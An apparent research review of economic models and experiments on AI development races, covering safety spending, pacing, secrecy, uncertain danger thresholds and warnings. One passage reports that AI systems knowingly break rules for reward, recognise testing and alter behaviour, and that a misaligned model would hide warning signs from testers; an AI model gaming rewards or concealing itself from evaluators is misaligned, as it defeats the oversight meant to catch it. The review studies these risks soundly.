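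Monitoring works in the same way. Suppose outsiders catch an unsafe team in half of all rounds, and the team earns nothing from the market in those rounds. In the million-round race, always-safe teams then do better than unsafe ones however small the risk of disaster. In the 100-round race, monitoring only lowers the risk above which always-safe teams do better from 78 to 77 percent, because a team that is caught still keeps any prize it wins.

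The advice to encourage risk-taking deserves more caution. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average income of the racing teams, so the advice doesn't account for harm to anyone else. The 50 percent in the last row is the share of a team's market income that it spends on safety, and would be 10 percent if safety cost a tenth of that income. The risk p covers the whole race, whatever its length, so a single unsafe round is far less dangerous in a long race than in a short one. If each round were equally dangerous in both, a 60 percent risk of disaster over 100 rounds would become a near certainty over 10,000.

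Some of the results also change with the number of teams and with who suffers from a disaster. With five teams in a short race, the range of risk in which teams are unsafe against their common interest widens to between 33 and 94 percent, because it takes only one unsafe team to win the prize. If a careful team also suffers from its rival's disaster, the results change little in a short race, but in a very long one the risk at which conditional safety spreads rises from 25 to 50 percent. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that unsafe development becomes less common in both short and long races when a few teams have many competitors and most have only a few.

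### Who pushes hardest in a long race

In Han and colleagues' model, a team's market income depends on its speed in the current round, not on the size of its lead. A real lab earns money today from progress it made last year, so it has a lead to defend. Older models of long races focus on the lead but leave out safety.

In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes. Their race resembles a tug-of-war that ends only when one side gets far enough ahead, so it could go on for ever.

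Konrad and Kovenock (2005), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, studied a version in which the side that spends more always wins the current battle. The two sides fight seriously only at one or two positions where their prospects are nearly balanced. Elsewhere, the weaker side more or less gives up. Which side is weaker depends on how much each wants to win, how far each is from victory, and how patient they are. Suppose one side values victory 10 percent more than the other. If each battle's delay takes 10 percent off the value of winning, that side loses its advantage once it is one step further from victory than its rival. If the delay takes off only 1 percent, it keeps the advantage until it is more than nine steps further away. So a large gap may not discourage a patient rival that badly wants to win.

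*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two firms that keep innovating with no final victory to win. A firm invests when it is well ahead, to put its lead beyond the rival's reach, and when it is behind, to recover before the gap becomes hopeless. Competition isn't generally fiercest when the firms are level.

If working harder means skipping tests, these models disagree about when an AI race would be most dangerous. Harris and Vickers's result suggests that the danger is greatest when the race is close. In Hörner's model, however, a leader with a comfortable lead may use its position to get further ahead. This casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's argument that a country in that position would use some of its lead to improve safety.

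Laboratory evidence is somewhat closer to Harris and Vickers. *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) predicts that small changes in an endless race determine whether competition continues or one firm becomes the entrenched leader and total research falls. Participants in the experiment were much less sensitive to such changes than predicted. They invested most when they were close together in the race, and most races drifted towards an entrenched leader.

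### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study an endless race in which racing creates danger. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for pacing, which means holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. They ask whether two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without a government forcing them to.

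Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, it can stop and start again. A safety threshold, representing things like the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate g. Since g is less than 1, a firm at full speed advances faster than the threshold. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a shared hazard of disaster, which may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

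Until then, firm i earns a flow payoff of

exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_i is its own capability and A_j its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β, which is smaller, how much it loses from its rival's. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.3. One more unit of capability then raises a firm's profit by 65 percent, and one more unit for its rival lowers it by 26 percent. If both advance by one unit, each earns 22 percent more. Development itself costs nothing, so danger is the only reason to slow down.

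Fudenberg and Koh compare two profiles, or plans for what both firms do in every situation. Under the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing profile, firms that are level at the threshold advance at speed g and stay level with it. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may pull further ahead for a while, but then waits for its rival and the threshold to catch up, unless they are so far behind that waiting isn't worth it.

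To see when pacing pays, start with two level firms at the threshold. Let r be the discount rate, and suppose for now that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β but may end at any time. For each unit of present income, a firm's future profits are worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

If both pace, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but there is no danger, and the value is

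1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

If the threshold rises at half of full speed (g = 0.5), the right-hand side is 0.1. Racing adds 10 percentage points a year to profit growth, so pacing is worthwhile only if racing would bring a hazard rate of at least 0.1 a year. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

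Each firm must also resist the temptation to race while the other paces. A firm that races alone soon becomes the more capable of the two, so it creates the same danger as if both were racing, and it earns at least as much as it would if both were. If racing together is worth more to the firms than pacing together, either firm can do at least that well by racing alone, and no agreement to pace will last.

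A firm gives up more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival, because it gains nothing from a slower rival. A leader that drops to speed g while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)α of growth, or 0.25. A firm that is level with a racing rival doesn't even reduce the danger by slowing down. Racing therefore remains a stable outcome until the effective hazard passes 0.25. The table gives one example from each of the three regions, with a discount rate of 0.3.

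| Hazard rate per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Profiles in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing only |

In the middle row, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. The RAND model produced the same coordination game when the prize was small. A firm can lose little by slowing first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different numbers, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again ends up with only about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced all along. But a firm that cares only about profit won't accept even that loss unless it expects its rival to slow down too.

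### Low risk and late starts

The top row may be the worst for everyone except the firms. With a hazard rate of 0.05, the chance of disaster is 39 percent within ten years and 92 percent within fifty. The firms race anyway, because the extra profit comes early and they discount the later years heavily. With a hazard rate of 0.30, they would pace, and there would be no danger. A safety improvement that cut the hazard rate from 0.12 to 0.08 could make disaster more likely, because it would make racing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the public's losses.

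Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe either. In the middle row, Fudenberg and Koh show that firms that respond to the whole history of the race can earn even more by taking turns to develop than by pacing. Taking turns pushes them above the threshold.

Firms also have to start pacing in time. Systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so waiting for safety to catch up brings risk as well as lost growth. With a hazard rate of 0.15, two level firms will wait about a year at most. If safety needs longer than that to catch up, they race forever, even under the pacing profile. With a hazard rate of 0.30, the limit is about 2.3 years. Firms that could have paced the race from the beginning may therefore be unable to slow it once they have let safety fall too far behind.

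### Safety progress, patience and secrecy

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries between the three regions fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1. Firms with a hazard rate of 0.15 then move from the middle region to the one where only pacing is stable. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when g is almost 1. A racing firm then pulls away from the threshold so slowly that it adds little danger.

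The firms in this model choose how much speed to give up, but they can't raise the threshold g by spending on safety. If they could pay for safety research that raised it for both, each would have some reason to let the other pay.

Patience helps firms pace if the danger grows as the race goes on. With a constant hazard, the discount rate cancels out, as the condition above shows. Suppose instead that the hazard rate rises by 0.1 for every unit of capability above the threshold. Firms with a discount rate of 0.3 then face an effective hazard of about 0.15 and could pace. Firms with a discount rate of 0.8 face an effective hazard of only about 0.07, and they race because they care too little about the dangerous years to come. A lab that may run out of money before its next funding round is likely to be impatient.

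Secrecy makes pacing harder. In an extension of the model, a firm deploys each new capability after a fixed lag. Until then, the capability doesn't affect profits or risk, and the firm's rival can't see it. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead for the length of the lag before its rival reacts. The rival can then match its speed but never catches up.

With the numbers used above and a hazard rate of 0.15, pacing holds if the lag is at most about 22 months. A firm that raced in secret for that long would earn about 31 percent more than in a level race for as long as both firms survived, just enough to offset the danger. The longest lag that permits pacing is about eight months at a hazard rate of 0.12 and more than four and a half years at 0.2. If the effective hazard is 0.25 or more, pacing can hold at any lag, because a firm loses by racing even if its rival never responds.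 Below 0.1, no lag is short enough for pacing to hold.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, follow their research from within. This argument for transparency is unusual because it rests only on the firms' profits. The case would be stronger if this extension of the model included the risk that an AI model causes a disaster before it is deployed.

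### A race long enough to punish a cheat

In the middle region, the threat of a race can keep both firms pacing. They pace as long as neither has ever sped up, and if either does, both race for ever. With a hazard rate of 0.15, a firm that sped up and was seen at once would reduce the value of its future from 5 to 4. Its rival would lose just as much, but the threat is still believable because racing is the best reply to a firm that races.

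A race for one final prize offers much less scope for this. Once a firm has won, its rival can no longer threaten it, and in Han and colleagues' 100-round race even a rival that retaliates after a single round is too late to save the prize. Without a finish line, the rival's response never stops mattering to a firm that speeds up. The lack of a finish line therefore lets firms enforce restraint at higher levels of danger, even though it keeps them racing at low ones.

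But the firms have to believe that the race is endless. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.15, and a firm that breaks away has a 1 percent chance of permanent dominance and otherwise ends up in the usual race, which is worth 4. Breaking away is then the better choice if dominance is worth more than 104, or about 21 times the value of pacing. So a lab could think it 99 percent likely that AI has no finish line and still not be deterred by the threat of an endless race.

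## Whether danger comes before the prize

A lab can collect its prize only if disaster doesn't come first, so the danger threshold matters as much as the finish line. If the prize lies below the threshold, a fast lab could in principle take it and stop. If the prize lies above the threshold, nobody gets it, and speed only brings disaster sooner. No lab knows where either point is, so each has to decide based on how likely each case is.

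### The odds of reaching the prize first

Suppose disaster strikes as soon as any lab passes an unknown level of capability. A simple model of this uncertainty is an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 units of capability. The chance that the threshold is more than x units away is e^(−x/10), which is 90 percent for one unit and 37 percent for ten. The hazard stays at 0.1 per unit however far the labs have come without disaster. The unknown threshold therefore works like the hazard rate in Loury's race, except that it applies per unit of capability instead of per year.

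Other beliefs give different hazards, and whether a safe record should worry or reassure a lab depends on which belief it holds. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 units, the mean is still 10, but the hazard rises from 0.05 per unit at the start to 0.1 after ten safe units and 0.2 after fifteen, because fewer possible locations remain. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that no threshold exists, and that if one does, its hazard is 0.1. The hazard again starts at 0.05, but ten safe units lower it to 0.027, because each safe step makes it more likely that there is no threshold.

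Now add a prize at an equally unknown level, with a rate of 0.2 per unit, and assume that its position has nothing to do with the danger's. The chance that the prize comes first is

0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2/3

Speed doesn't appear in this formula. Labs that advance two units a year instead of one double their yearly chances of reaching the prize and of reaching the danger, so the odds that the prize comes first stay at two to one. Going faster changes only when the race ends and which lab is in front then. Safety work changes the odds. If it halves the danger rate to 0.05, the prize comes first 80 percent of the time.

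Leading can still be much better than finishing second. If the prize is worth 50 and there is a 1/3 chance of a disaster in which each lab loses 100, the leader's expected payoff is 2/3 × 50 − 1/3 × 100, or zero, and the second lab's is about −33. Both would have had zero for certain if nobody had raced.

These odds are too favourable if the race continues after someone wins the prize. Labs that went on for another five units would have a 39 percent chance of crossing the danger threshold in that time. The two thresholds may also be linked. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that rapid self-improvement could give one competitor a decisive lead, but would also make AI more likely to escape human control. Suppose that half of the breakthroughs that could deliver the prize also cause a disaster, and that nothing else does. Each threshold is as far away on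 average as before, but the chance of a prize without a disaster falls from two thirds to a half.

### What delay buys

Advancing more slowly changes these odds only if safety knowledge grows over time. Suppose research halves the danger rate every two years, however fast the labs advance. Labs that advance four units a year then have a 27 percent chance of meeting the danger before the prize. At two units a year the chance is 22 percent, and at one unit a year it is 16 percent. The prize is equally far away in all three cases, but slower labs know more about safety by the time they reach each level. Fudenberg and Koh's rising safety threshold is a similar idea.

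Delay can also add danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes two sources of danger. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. Like the 0.1 per unit above, it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. State hazard comes from keeping a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. Going slower by itself adds to state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, but safety research done in the meantime lowers both.

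A pause therefore reduces the total danger only if a month of research removes more of the future hazard than the current model adds in that month. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, in which a month of safety research at the usual rate removes about 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At the start, a month's pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.12, while the model in use adds only 0.002. With Gan's numbers, the two amounts are equal at about month 16, and a pause after that makes disaster more likely if development then resumes at its old pace. Moving the idle computing power into safety research postpones this point by less than a month. Aschenbrenner's plan to stop in the middle of an intelligence explosion could therefore come too late, because the models already in use might be too dangerous to keep using during the pause.

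The 8.3 percent comes from the forecasters' guess about regulation, and nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan shows how this uncertainty affects a government that promises both to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling of about 1.6 percent per company and to delay AI by no more than a year. In the scenario, safety research has to halve the final model's hazard almost six times to bring it under the ceiling. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months are not enough, and the government cannot keep both promises under any rule.

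### Deploying before a rival

Labs that know delay would make them safer may still not wait. In Tan's model, two countries can each deploy AGI at any time, and the chance that it is safe after τ years of safety research is

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where λ is the speed of learning. As in the earlier example of this model, the expected loss from a disaster cancels, so a country prefers to go first as soon as π times the prize exceeds the cost of deploying.

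That example took the chance of a safe system as given. Its numbers (a prize of 50, a deployment cost of 3 and a loss of 100) also show how safe a system must be before a country wants to deploy it. The last column of the table assumes that research halves the chance of disaster every two years.

| Condition | Chance of safety required | Research time |
|---|---|---|
| Going first is better than going second | 6% | 2 months |
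| Going first is better than nobody deploying | 69% | 3.3 years |
| The two countries gain on balance | 81% | 4.8 years |

The "suicide region" lies between 6 and 69 percent. In this range, a country that expects its rival to deploy will go first at an expected loss. A worse disaster would raise only the upper limit. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Holding back doesn't protect a country whose rival is about to deploy the same dangerous AI.

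Tan acknowledges several simplifying assumptions: there are only two countries, they would lose equally from a disaster, and they can't learn faster by investing more in safety. Tan argues that the result holds with more players. Unequal losses wouldn't change it either, since each country's comparison involves only its own loss.

A more serious limitation is that Tan compares the payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves it to future research to account for the value of being able to wait. Tan notes that in ordinary models of investment, enough uncertainty can make this value so large that both firms hold back. Here, waiting would make deployment safer. If a country deploys when the chance of safety is 6 percent, each country has an expected payoff of about −94. If both waited 6.6 years, until the chance of safety was 90 percent, and each then had an even chance of going first, the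 expected payoff would be 11 each.

Roussel and colleagues reach a different conclusion because, in their model, a state that pauses makes disaster less likely. Whether fear of disaster can restrain a lab therefore depends on how much the lab's own restraint lowers the risk. That depends on how well anyone knows where the danger is.

### Groups that know where the danger is

Economists have studied this problem in experiments designed with climate change in mind. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each, and every chip contributed earned each of the ten members €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Before deciding, each student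 proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the number was equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel chose it after they had contributed. In each condition, half of the groups faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. Of the 20 that didn't, 16 contributed so little that the loss was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80 percent chance of it. Groups that knew the threshold contributed a little over 150 chips on average, compared with just under 80 for those that didn't. Yet the groups that didn't know it proposed higher targets, averaging about 166 chips. Their members pledged about 16 chips each and contributed about eight. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

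The cost of an additional expensive chip explains the result. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowered the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the person who paid for it. With the €0.05 return, that person got back €0.20 for €1. If the range were only ten chips wide, one more chip would lower the chance by 10 points and bring back €1.55. In theory, cooperation can hold when the range is no wider than the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of a chip, or about 15.8 chips.

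Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150:

| Possible thresholds | Width of the range | Result for ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Eight avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | Four were certain to avoid it; the others had at least a 30% chance |
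| 140 to 160 | 20 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it |

The results in the first and last rows match those of the earlier experiment and may come from the same groups. The rows in between are more striking because widening the range from ten chips to 20 was enough to end cooperation, as the theory predicted.

### From poker chips to AI labs

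Nobody knows the danger threshold for AI to within a few percent. If labs behaved like these students, they would announce ambitious safety goals, promise somewhat less, and do even less than they promised. But the dividing line moves with the stakes. If the students had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the line would have been at 100 chips, and cooperation could in theory have survived even the widest range. A lab's losses in a catastrophe could exceed the cost of slowing down by far more than that. Barrett and Dannenberg couldn't test stakes this large because each student started with only €31. Even at high stakes, contributing nothing would remain an equilibrium, so group members would still have to trust each other.

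Other differences make cooperation harder for labs. A student saved at most a euro by keeping a chip, whereas a lab that refuses to slow down may win the prize. A generous student could also make up for a selfish one because the group's chips were added together, but careful labs can't make up for a reckless one if it can cross the danger threshold alone. Even in the experiment, each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold did so because one member gave far less than promised.

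Unlike labs, the students also knew the odds, but it isn't clear how much this matters. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* describes some studies in which groups did better when they knew the probabilities of the possible thresholds, and others that found no significant difference.

The biggest difference may be that the students paid before they learned the threshold, whereas labs advance one step at a time. Labs could learn about the danger on the way and change course, or they could find the threshold only by crossing it.

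### Whether a warning would come first

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested the effect of a warning that arrives partway through a game. They gave 240 people $40 each and put them into groups of six. Over ten rounds, each person could pay up to $4 a round into their group's fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a narrower range.

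| What the groups knew | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| $84 to $156 from round 6 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 from round 6 | 61% |

The precise warning significantly increased contributions, but with only ten groups in each row, the rise from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance. The vague warning didn't help. Even with the precise one, only two groups in ten paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although this was just $2 more per person than an equal share of $120.

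Tan expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow a race. It might convince countries that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that loss cancels out of their decision to deploy. A country that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's might even hurry, to keep the rival from deploying first. In Tan's view, such a disaster would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy a system without a safety certificate. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment also responded little to uncertainty about the size of the loss, but strongly to uncertainty about the threshold. A warning may therefore do more good by showing how near the danger is than by showing how bad it would be.

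A warning has to come in time to help. Suppose the odds are two to one that labs reach the prize before the danger, so the chance of meeting the danger first is a third. If half of all danger thresholds give a clear warning beforehand, and labs always stop and remove the danger when they see one, that chance falls to a sixth. It remains a third if the warnings come only after the threshold or the labs ignore them.

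Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, before it had taken control. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. But they note that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A sufficiently capable misaligned system would have a reason to hide the signs testers look for.

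A clean test result is more reassuring when the test catches a larger share of dangerous models. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its new model is dangerous, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches nine dangerous models in ten, a clean result lowers the probability of danger to 9 percent. If it catches only two in ten, the probability is still 44 percent. Researchers could estimate the catch rate by deliberately training dangerous tendencies into models and measuring how often testers find them without being told about them. The estimate would be most useful if it also covered models that can recognise when they are being tested.

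## What labs can know about their rivals

A lab that wants to slow down for safety has to guess what its rivals are doing. It can try their released models but not the ones they are still developing. Even if the labs showed each other everything, they might disagree about who was ahead, because there is no clear finish line to measure from. A lab whose models write the best code and a lab whose models do the best biology can each believe that it leads, or fear that it trails. If labs don't agree on what counts as progress, it is also hard for them to tell whether a rival has slowed down.

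### Racing without knowing who is ahead

Grishagin, Sergeyev and Silipo (2001), in *Firms' R&D decisions under incomplete information*, studied a patent race between firms that don't know their relative positions. Firms that start level go as fast as they can. A firm that starts with an advantage keeps its rival out, but gives up a significant part of its monopoly profit to do so. The firms waste more of the prize when it is large and research is cheap.

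Those firms waste only money, but the model in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) also includes safety. Its two states face the same choice as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where s is a team's safety and e is the gap between winning and losing. But here the better performer doesn't always win. Each state's chance of winning follows the same formula as in Roussel and colleagues' model, with m, the decisiveness of the race, in place of 1/σ. The larger m is, the less luck matters.

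Suppose both states know that they are exactly level. A state that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by mε/4. The gain and the loss, worked out as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, balance when mse/4 = 1/2, which gives

s = 2/(me)

or full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With m at 6 and e at 0.9, s is 0.37 and the probability of disaster is 63 percent.

Suppose both states know that one leads by 1, which is as much as a state can gain by abandoning safety altogether. The leader then chooses full safety. The laggard chooses a safety level of only 0.30, but it wins just 15 percent of the time, so the probability of disaster is about 10 percent.

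Overestimating a rival does the most harm when the leader is comfortably ahead. If the leader in this example wrongly thought that the two were level, it would cut its safety to 0.37, and the probability of disaster would return to 63 percent. A state that is level but thinks it is behind by 1 reduces its safety less, from 0.37 to 0.30. Two level states that each thought they were ahead by 1 would both be fully safe. So the effect of having no agreed measure of progress depends on whether labs overestimate or underestimate their rivals. Labs that judge themselves by the tests they do best on may be more careful than their actual position warrants, while labs that imagine the worst about their rivals' unreleased models will be less careful.

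Fear of a rival's hidden progress drove the American atomic bomb project. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point to the race for intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so its overestimate can't explain most of the build-up.

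### When secrecy is safer

Publishing both states' capabilities makes them more careful if it reveals a wide gap and more reckless if it reveals a narrow one. Which effect matters more depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. In an example with e at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous than keeping them secret if m is above about 6, and safer if m is below that. In a decisive race, two states that know they are level take enormous risks. As m falls, they quickly become more careful, whereas weak states that know only their own capability keep taking large risks. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which m is infinite. For every value of m, including this one, a race in which states don't even know their own capability is at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own.

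Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, to illustrate the danger of a close public race. President Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority for the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite within four months, after a failed attempt in December. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they can't test it, because they differed in many other ways.

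The early history of the atomic bomb suggests why an unclear goal might make a race safer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the race had become more decisive. The danger depends on how decisive the racers believe the race to be, so exaggerated claims that AI is close to a breakthrough could make the AI race more dangerous.

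All of these results assume that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. If the loser's technology matters just as much, each state benefits less from its own caution. With e at 0.9, safety falls by as much as 45 percent in the case where nobody knows any capability.

### When a laggard gives up

A lab can know exactly who is ahead and still not know what the laggard will do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance through three levels, with each state able to see the other's level. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at the top level can deploy without danger.

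A simplified version shows when a laggard gives up. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. Losing costs e, and a disaster costs 1. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. The chance of winning is worth we, and the added risk costs d(1 − e), so the gamble pays if

e > d/(w + d)

If gambling gives the laggard a 10 percent chance of winning and a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, it gambles when losing is more than a third as bad as a disaster. If it is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 1 percent, it gambles only when losing is more than 83 percent as bad. A state that learns it is far behind therefore gives up if it has little chance of winning and can tolerate losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on contests by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir in which laggards also give up once they learn their position.

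In Stafford and colleagues' model, the most dangerous laggard is desperate but still has a fair chance of winning. If it catches up, it can deploy the same version of the technology with less risk, so a level race can be safer than one with a gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach the opposite result because capability in their model helps a state win but doesn't make its technology safer. For AI, it matters whether the knowledge a lab needs to catch up is also the knowledge it needs to keep its AI systems under control.

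Good news about safety can also make a race more dangerous. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, where e is 0.3, both states hold back their most powerful version in the safest equilibrium if each attempt to use it carries a risk of disaster above about 20 percent. If safety research lowers that risk to 16 percent, they always use it, and the overall danger rises. Once the states use it at every stage, further safety improvements reduce the danger.

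### What a lab reveals by speaking

In the models so far, someone outside the race decides what the racers know, but a real lab chooses what to reveal, and a large prize is a reason to reveal less. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that can develop a product with an old technology or look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and sell its rival a licence, but the patent shows the rival that it is behind. The rival may then stop its own search and rush to finish with the old technology, which strengthens its position in bargaining over the licence. If the prize is large and the law strongly protects firms that were already using a technology in secret, firms hide their breakthroughs.

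*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines a lab that can publish proof of a hazard so that others can protect themselves. The proof doesn't directly reveal the lab's progress, but finding a dangerous capability suggests that the lab has an advanced model, and a rival that infers this may speed up. That would hurt an advanced lab most, so advanced labs keep quiet more often.

Suppose that 60 percent of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced, and that a rival speeds up after a warning only if it thinks the chance that the warning came from an advanced lab is at least 50 percent. A lab gains 2 from giving a warning but also loses an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses a further 2 and any other lab a further 1. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, so advanced labs report 10 percent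 of their findings and the others report 15 percent. Half of the warnings therefore come from advanced labs.

If a subsidy raises the value of a warning from 2 to 3, the labs publish 50 percent more warnings, but the rival speeds up after 75 percent of them, so it speeds up more than twice as often as before. Anyone who looked only at the warnings would miss this, because half of them would still come from advanced labs.

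Ding proves that a lab's warnings reduce risk on balance, even though they sometimes speed up a rival, if the lab's only reward for warning others is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. This result may not hold if the lab also gains from warning in other ways. A confidential channel for some reports can make rivals less likely to respond to each public warning.

Some evidence suggests that AI labs react to signs of progress elsewhere. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough by others. Ding also discusses Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity programme soon afterwards, but the public record can't show whether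 the announcement was the reason. Anthropic had also published the model's test results, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the announcement alone.

### When firms can see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask why such an agreement is so hard to reach.

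The two firms in the model advance at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart after stopping. The shared risk of disaster comes only from the leader's progress and ends once both have stopped. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves.

A firm stops when the proportional gain in future profits from one more small step no longer exceeds the hazard rate, which is the risk that the step causes a disaster and wipes out those profits. If a step would raise profits by 3 percent, the firm takes it when the risk is 2 percent but stops when the risk is 4 percent.

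How far the race goes depends on what each firm assumes about its rival. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's income is its share of a market that grows with its own technology. Progress adds to income at a rate of 0.3 by growing the market and, when the firms are level, another 0.5 by taking customers from the rival. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows steadily. The table gives three stopping points and the probability of disaster before the leader reaches each one.

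| Who decides when to stop | Stopping point | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The two firms as one | 1.0 | 22% |
| A firm whose rival never left the start | 1.9 | 44% |
| A firm that always thinks its level rival is about to stop | 3.5 | 78% |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the leader always ends up between the last two points. They call the firm in the second row a monopolist. A real firm goes at least as far as the monopolist because a rival with better technology makes the firm's own progress at least as valuable relative to its profits.

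The firm in the last row is too optimistic because it expects to pull ahead of a rival that is keeping up. If even this firm would gain nothing by continuing, a realistic firm would do worse. Either firm can then safely stop, because its rival will see it stop and, once alone in the race, will want to stop too.

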